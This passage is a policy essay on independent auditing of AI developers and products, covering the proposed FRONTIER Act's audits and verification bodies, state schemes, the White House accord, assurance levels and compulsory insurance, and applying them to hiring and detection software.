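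The sponsors' text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its requirements depend on the developer's size.

| Developer of a frontier model | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Compulsory outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual audit |
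| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Annual audit and continuing assessment by an IVO |
| All others | Any | Any | None |

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, and hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it followed that framework. The government would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. Above that minimum, a company that promises less has an easier audit to pass.

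The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the result. But an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the developer. The developer must give the auditor the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, but can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the premises.

The IVO has to decide whether the developer's precautions are good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if they make the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the bill does not specify how to measure either. Each IVO proposes its own methods when it applies for a licence, and a Commerce Department official decides whether they are adequate. Two licensed IVOs could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model, and the developer could hire the one with the easier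 test. The bill's section on IVOs does not prohibit developers from replacing a strict IVO.

An IVO must report at least every six months. It sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot hide a bad one from officials. The developer has 14 days to say how it will carry out the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO then has a week to judge whether the plan is adequate. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model.

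The public would see a redacted report, but would have more protection than readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic had. The IVO must describe any important limits on its access. If the federal attorney general, or a state attorney general who has joined the scheme, thinks a redaction goes too far, the Commerce Department must review it. Researchers and journalists cannot require such a review, and they could not get the department's copies of the reports through freedom-of-information requests.

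A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for a violation. For a company with about $1.7 billion in annual revenue, just enough to reach the top tier, a year-long violation could cost up to 22 percent of that revenue. However, the fines are for failures such as not hiring an IVO, withholding access or not answering a report. Under the bill, later regulations would determine when a developer must make the corrections an IVO recommends.

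The bill also forbids developers from knowingly making false statements in the reports they must publish about new models. This is weaker than the FTC's reasonable-basis rule, under which a seller who states an untested figure breaks the law even if they sincerely believe it.

### What would keep the bill's IVOs honest?

Before licensing an IVO, the government must find that it is independent of the AI industry. The bill leaves the detailed rules on conflicts of interest to regulations, but it says when an IVO must lose its licence. One ground is that a model the IVO verified lacked adequate precautions. The IVO can keep its licence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make, so IVOs have a good reason to report problems in writing.

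The Commerce Department can also order another assessment to check an IVO's findings. This resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat, except that the engineers there returned to factories chosen at random, while department officials would decide when to order another assessment.

Proving that an IVO was too lenient about catastrophes is much harder than proving that an auditor misreported smoke. Suppose a model had a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, far more than most people would accept. It would still have a 60 percent chance of going ten years without causing one (0.95^10), and an IVO that passed it every year would look competent. Each IVO would also have few clients, because few companies spend $10 billion on AI in three years. The threat of losing its licence would therefore deter an IVO only if officials caught a large share of its false passes.

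An IVO that made a bad mistake would probably not have to pay damages. The bill protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Some protection may be necessary, since few firms would accept work in which one error could bankrupt them. But with this protection, an IVO risks its licence and little of its capital. The bill also requires an annual report to Congress on whether IVOs are independent of the industry, which could reveal that the incentives are not working.

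Fathom (2026), which had promoted the idea of independent verification, welcomed the bill as the most complete federal framework for it yet. Two weeks later its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, published a commentary with Hadfield, *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026). In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) called the bill a meaningful step forward but said oversight would begin too late unless companies kept records as events happened and verification was truly independent. His point about records applies to ordinary products too. An auditor who arrives a year after a vendor tested its essay detector cannot tell which unfavourable results the vendor threw away unless somebody recorded them at the time.

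The bill would also prevent states from imposing new audit or verification requirements on developers for catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, states could still regulate how customers use AI and enforce their general laws. A law like New York City's, which regulates employers' use of hiring software, would probably remain in force.

### Connecticut and California

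Some states have given private verification a role in lawsuits. AI Frontiers reports that Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 creating a multi-year pilot program. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations. A company certified by one of them would have an advantage in court but could still lose.

California's SB 813, which Fathom supported, would have let developers earn protection from liability for harm by meeting the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general. The bill failed in the 2026 session. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

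Legal protection gives companies a reason to volunteer for an assessment, but it also makes lenient assessors more attractive. If a bad product gets a certificate that blocks lawsuits, its victims lose both the protection of an honest assessment and the chance to sue. Shavell's analysis of regulation and liability suggests that it would be better to require products to meet a minimum standard and still allow lawsuits against their makers. Connecticut's pilot is closer to this approach than California's bill was.

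### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed a two-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies building frontier models should have four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
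- an internal team that checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that also checks the controls; and
- an independent committee of the board that receives the findings and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord creates no legal requirements. It says turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

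Sending the auditor's report to independent directors could help, because the managers who ran the controls would have a harder time suppressing it. But the directors still work for the company, and they need not share what they learn with customers or a regulator.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not specify who is qualified to conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire experts to examine all its controls, another could hire the consultancy that designed its controls and exclude the largest risks from the assessment, and both could say they had kept their promise. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business ties, published methods and outside checks on the quality of their work.

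Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments and would benefit if strict qualifications kept out cheaper competitors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, also says that a credible market protects auditors who do proper work "from being undercut by those who don't." The argument has some support despite this self-interest, since low fees in Gujarat left honest auditors hardly able to compete. But qualifications would not have solved the problem there, because the same auditors reported more honestly once their incentives changed.

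Desai also warns that smaller developers must be able to afford assessments. If only large auditing firms could qualify, their fees might give established AI companies another advantage over new ones.

### How much assurance does an audit give?

When a company announces that it has passed an audit, readers may not know whether the auditor spent a week reading policies or a year examining systems. The frontier AI auditing proposal of January 2026 addresses this problem with four AI Assurance Levels, which range from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Auditors would check companies' safety and security claims against confidential evidence. The proposal says publishing more information is not enough, because many important details are legitimately secret and outsiders need experts to interpret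 them.

A similar scale would be useful for claims about accuracy and bias. At the lowest level, an auditor could test Workado's detector on a few hundred blog posts, which would have been enough to refute the 98 percent claim. At a higher level, the auditor could inspect the training data and earlier test results. At the highest level, it could buy access under another name and repeat the test after every update. A vendor that advertised a "level 1 audit" would tell buyers more than one that advertised a "third-party audit", as long as somebody stopped auditors from exaggerating their level.

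The level describes how thorough a check is meant to be, but an auditor afraid of losing the client can still soften its conclusions. CDT, a digital rights group, argued in its 2025 report *Assessing AI* that no single scope or degree of independence suits every purpose. On that view, an effective assessment needs a clear goal, a scope that fits it, and an assessor independent enough for those who will rely on the result. A vendor looking for faults before release can use its own consultant, but a rejected job applicant has good reason to want an assessor whom neither the vendor nor the employer chose.

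### Compulsory insurance

An AI Frontiers essay objects that if developers hire their own IVOs, one that passes everyone may get more business than a strict one. The essay proposes that governments require developers to carry liability insurance instead. Developers would still choose and pay their insurers, but an insurer that underestimated the risk could lose its own money on claims. It would therefore want to inspect developers honestly and charge those with weak precautions more.

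LawAI, the research organisation that republished the essay, makes a broader case for insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but has little reason to pay for that protection. An insurer that covers most of the neighbourhood saves money on all the houses, so it has a stronger reason to encourage or pay for fire safety. LawAI says insurance tends to improve safety when customers had too little reason to be careful before they bought it.

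Insurers need to understand a risk before they can price it. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, they cannot see which models their customers use, what they use them for, or whether those customers have the safety controls they claim. Insurers therefore can't charge careless customers more, and the riskiest companies may be the most eager to buy. CSIS says that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers never developed the means to verify customers' security and learned to price the risk without doing much to reduce it.

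Some insurers would prefer to avoid the risk. Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions* cites a *Financial Times* report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators to let them limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. If a law required developers to buy cover and nobody would sell it, the law would amount to a ban. Insurers might also need outside auditors to inspect developers, but they would have more reason than developers to choose strict auditors.

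Insurance would help less with bias, because it covers only the claims that victims bring. In the Shavell example, the high-risk vendor's product could do $196,000 of harm, but victims sued only a quarter of the time, so an insurer would expect to pay $49,000 per harm and would set its price to match. The vendor would still spend $6,000 on care instead of the ideal $13,000, even if the insurer could see exactly how careful it was. Compulsory insurance solves the problem of a vendor that can't pay, but it doesn't help a rejected applicant who never learns that the software was at fault. Public tests could help by giving more victims the evidence to sue, which would also raise the premiums of vendors with biased products.

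| Arrangement | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | What the evaluator risks by being lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Developer | Developer | Mainly its reputation |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Developer, from licensed bodies | Developer | Its licence |
| White House accord | Not specified | Not specified | Mainly its reputation |
| Compulsory insurance | Developer picks the insurer | Developer, through premiums | Its own money |

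### What would carry over to everyday products?

Most of these schemes concern catastrophes. Under the FRONTIER Act, a risk counts only if it involves a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A résumé screener that unfairly rejected a million applicants would not count. The White House accord deals with frontier models and dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

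Everyday claims are in some ways better suited to these methods. A second tester can measure a detector's error rate soon after the first, so nobody has to wait for a disaster to learn whether the first result was right. There are also many more vendors, so an auditor need not depend on two or three clients.

Lawmakers could borrow the simplest part of the FRONTIER Act, an audit of a company against its own published statements. A vendor would have to publish its product's accuracy and its false positive and false negative rates for each relevant group, and an auditor would check the figures. The government would not have to decide how much error is acceptable or which meaning of fairness is right. A vendor could still pass with poor figures, as a developer could with a weak framework. But customers can compare error rates more easily than frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

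These results should be public, along with the number of cases and the method. A table of errors would reveal few trade secrets, and rivals, buyers and researchers could check it for mistakes. The auditor could keep personal records and hidden test questions confidential. The FRONTIER Act's reviews of redactions would be useful here too, especially if researchers could also request them.

It would also be easier to assign auditors at random for hiring software than in the frontier industry. A regulator could keep a list of qualified firms and randomly draw one for each product, leaving out any that had worked for the vendor. The vendor could object to a conflict of interest but not choose the replacement. Auditors could no longer win work by being lenient, so they would have less to fear from reporting faults. The regulator would still need to repeat some tests, because auditors could save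 money by doing the work badly.

Pooled funding would keep an auditor's pay from depending on the vendor's approval, and it could also reduce the burden on small firms. In the earlier résumé example, each vendor paid $200,000 for an audit, which came to $1,000 per customer for the vendor with 200 customers and $20,000 per customer for its rival with ten. If every customer screens 1,000 applicants a year, a levy of about $1.90 per applicant would raise the $400,000 needed for both audits. The larger vendor would pay about $381,000 and the smaller one about $19,000, which is roughly $1,900 per customer for both.

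The larger vendor would surely object to paying for most of its rival's audit. Full audits of products with hardly any users would also waste money, so the smallest vendors might get a cheaper black-box test. A levy could be modeled on the fee that the FRONTIER Act charges large developers to run the government's register of them, although the Act leaves developers to hire their own auditors and IVOs.

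Uninvited testers would still need legal protection under a licensing scheme, which could weaken their position if vendors dismissed any test by an unlicensed researcher. The FRONTIER Act gives IVOs access and immunity but gives independent researchers neither, though any member of the public could report a serious safety incident confidentially. Knight Institute's *Responsible AI regulation supporting independent researchers* describes a paper in which 34 experts call for legal protection for such researchers and better ways to report flaws and coordinate their handling. A law on everyday products could include a safe harbour like the one Longpre and colleagues proposed, and could extend it to researchers the vendor had not approved.

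A law could also require the regulator to respond to credible outside results. In the résumé example, the university team found that the software favoured typically white names, but it could not make the vendor do anything. Under a combined scheme, the team could send its 2,000 pairs of results to the regulator, which would assign an auditor to repeat the test on the current version and inspect the software. The mandated audit missed this fault because the invented law allowed any impact ratio of 0.80 or more, and the software's was 0.85. The new auditor would check specifically whether changing only the name changed the decision.
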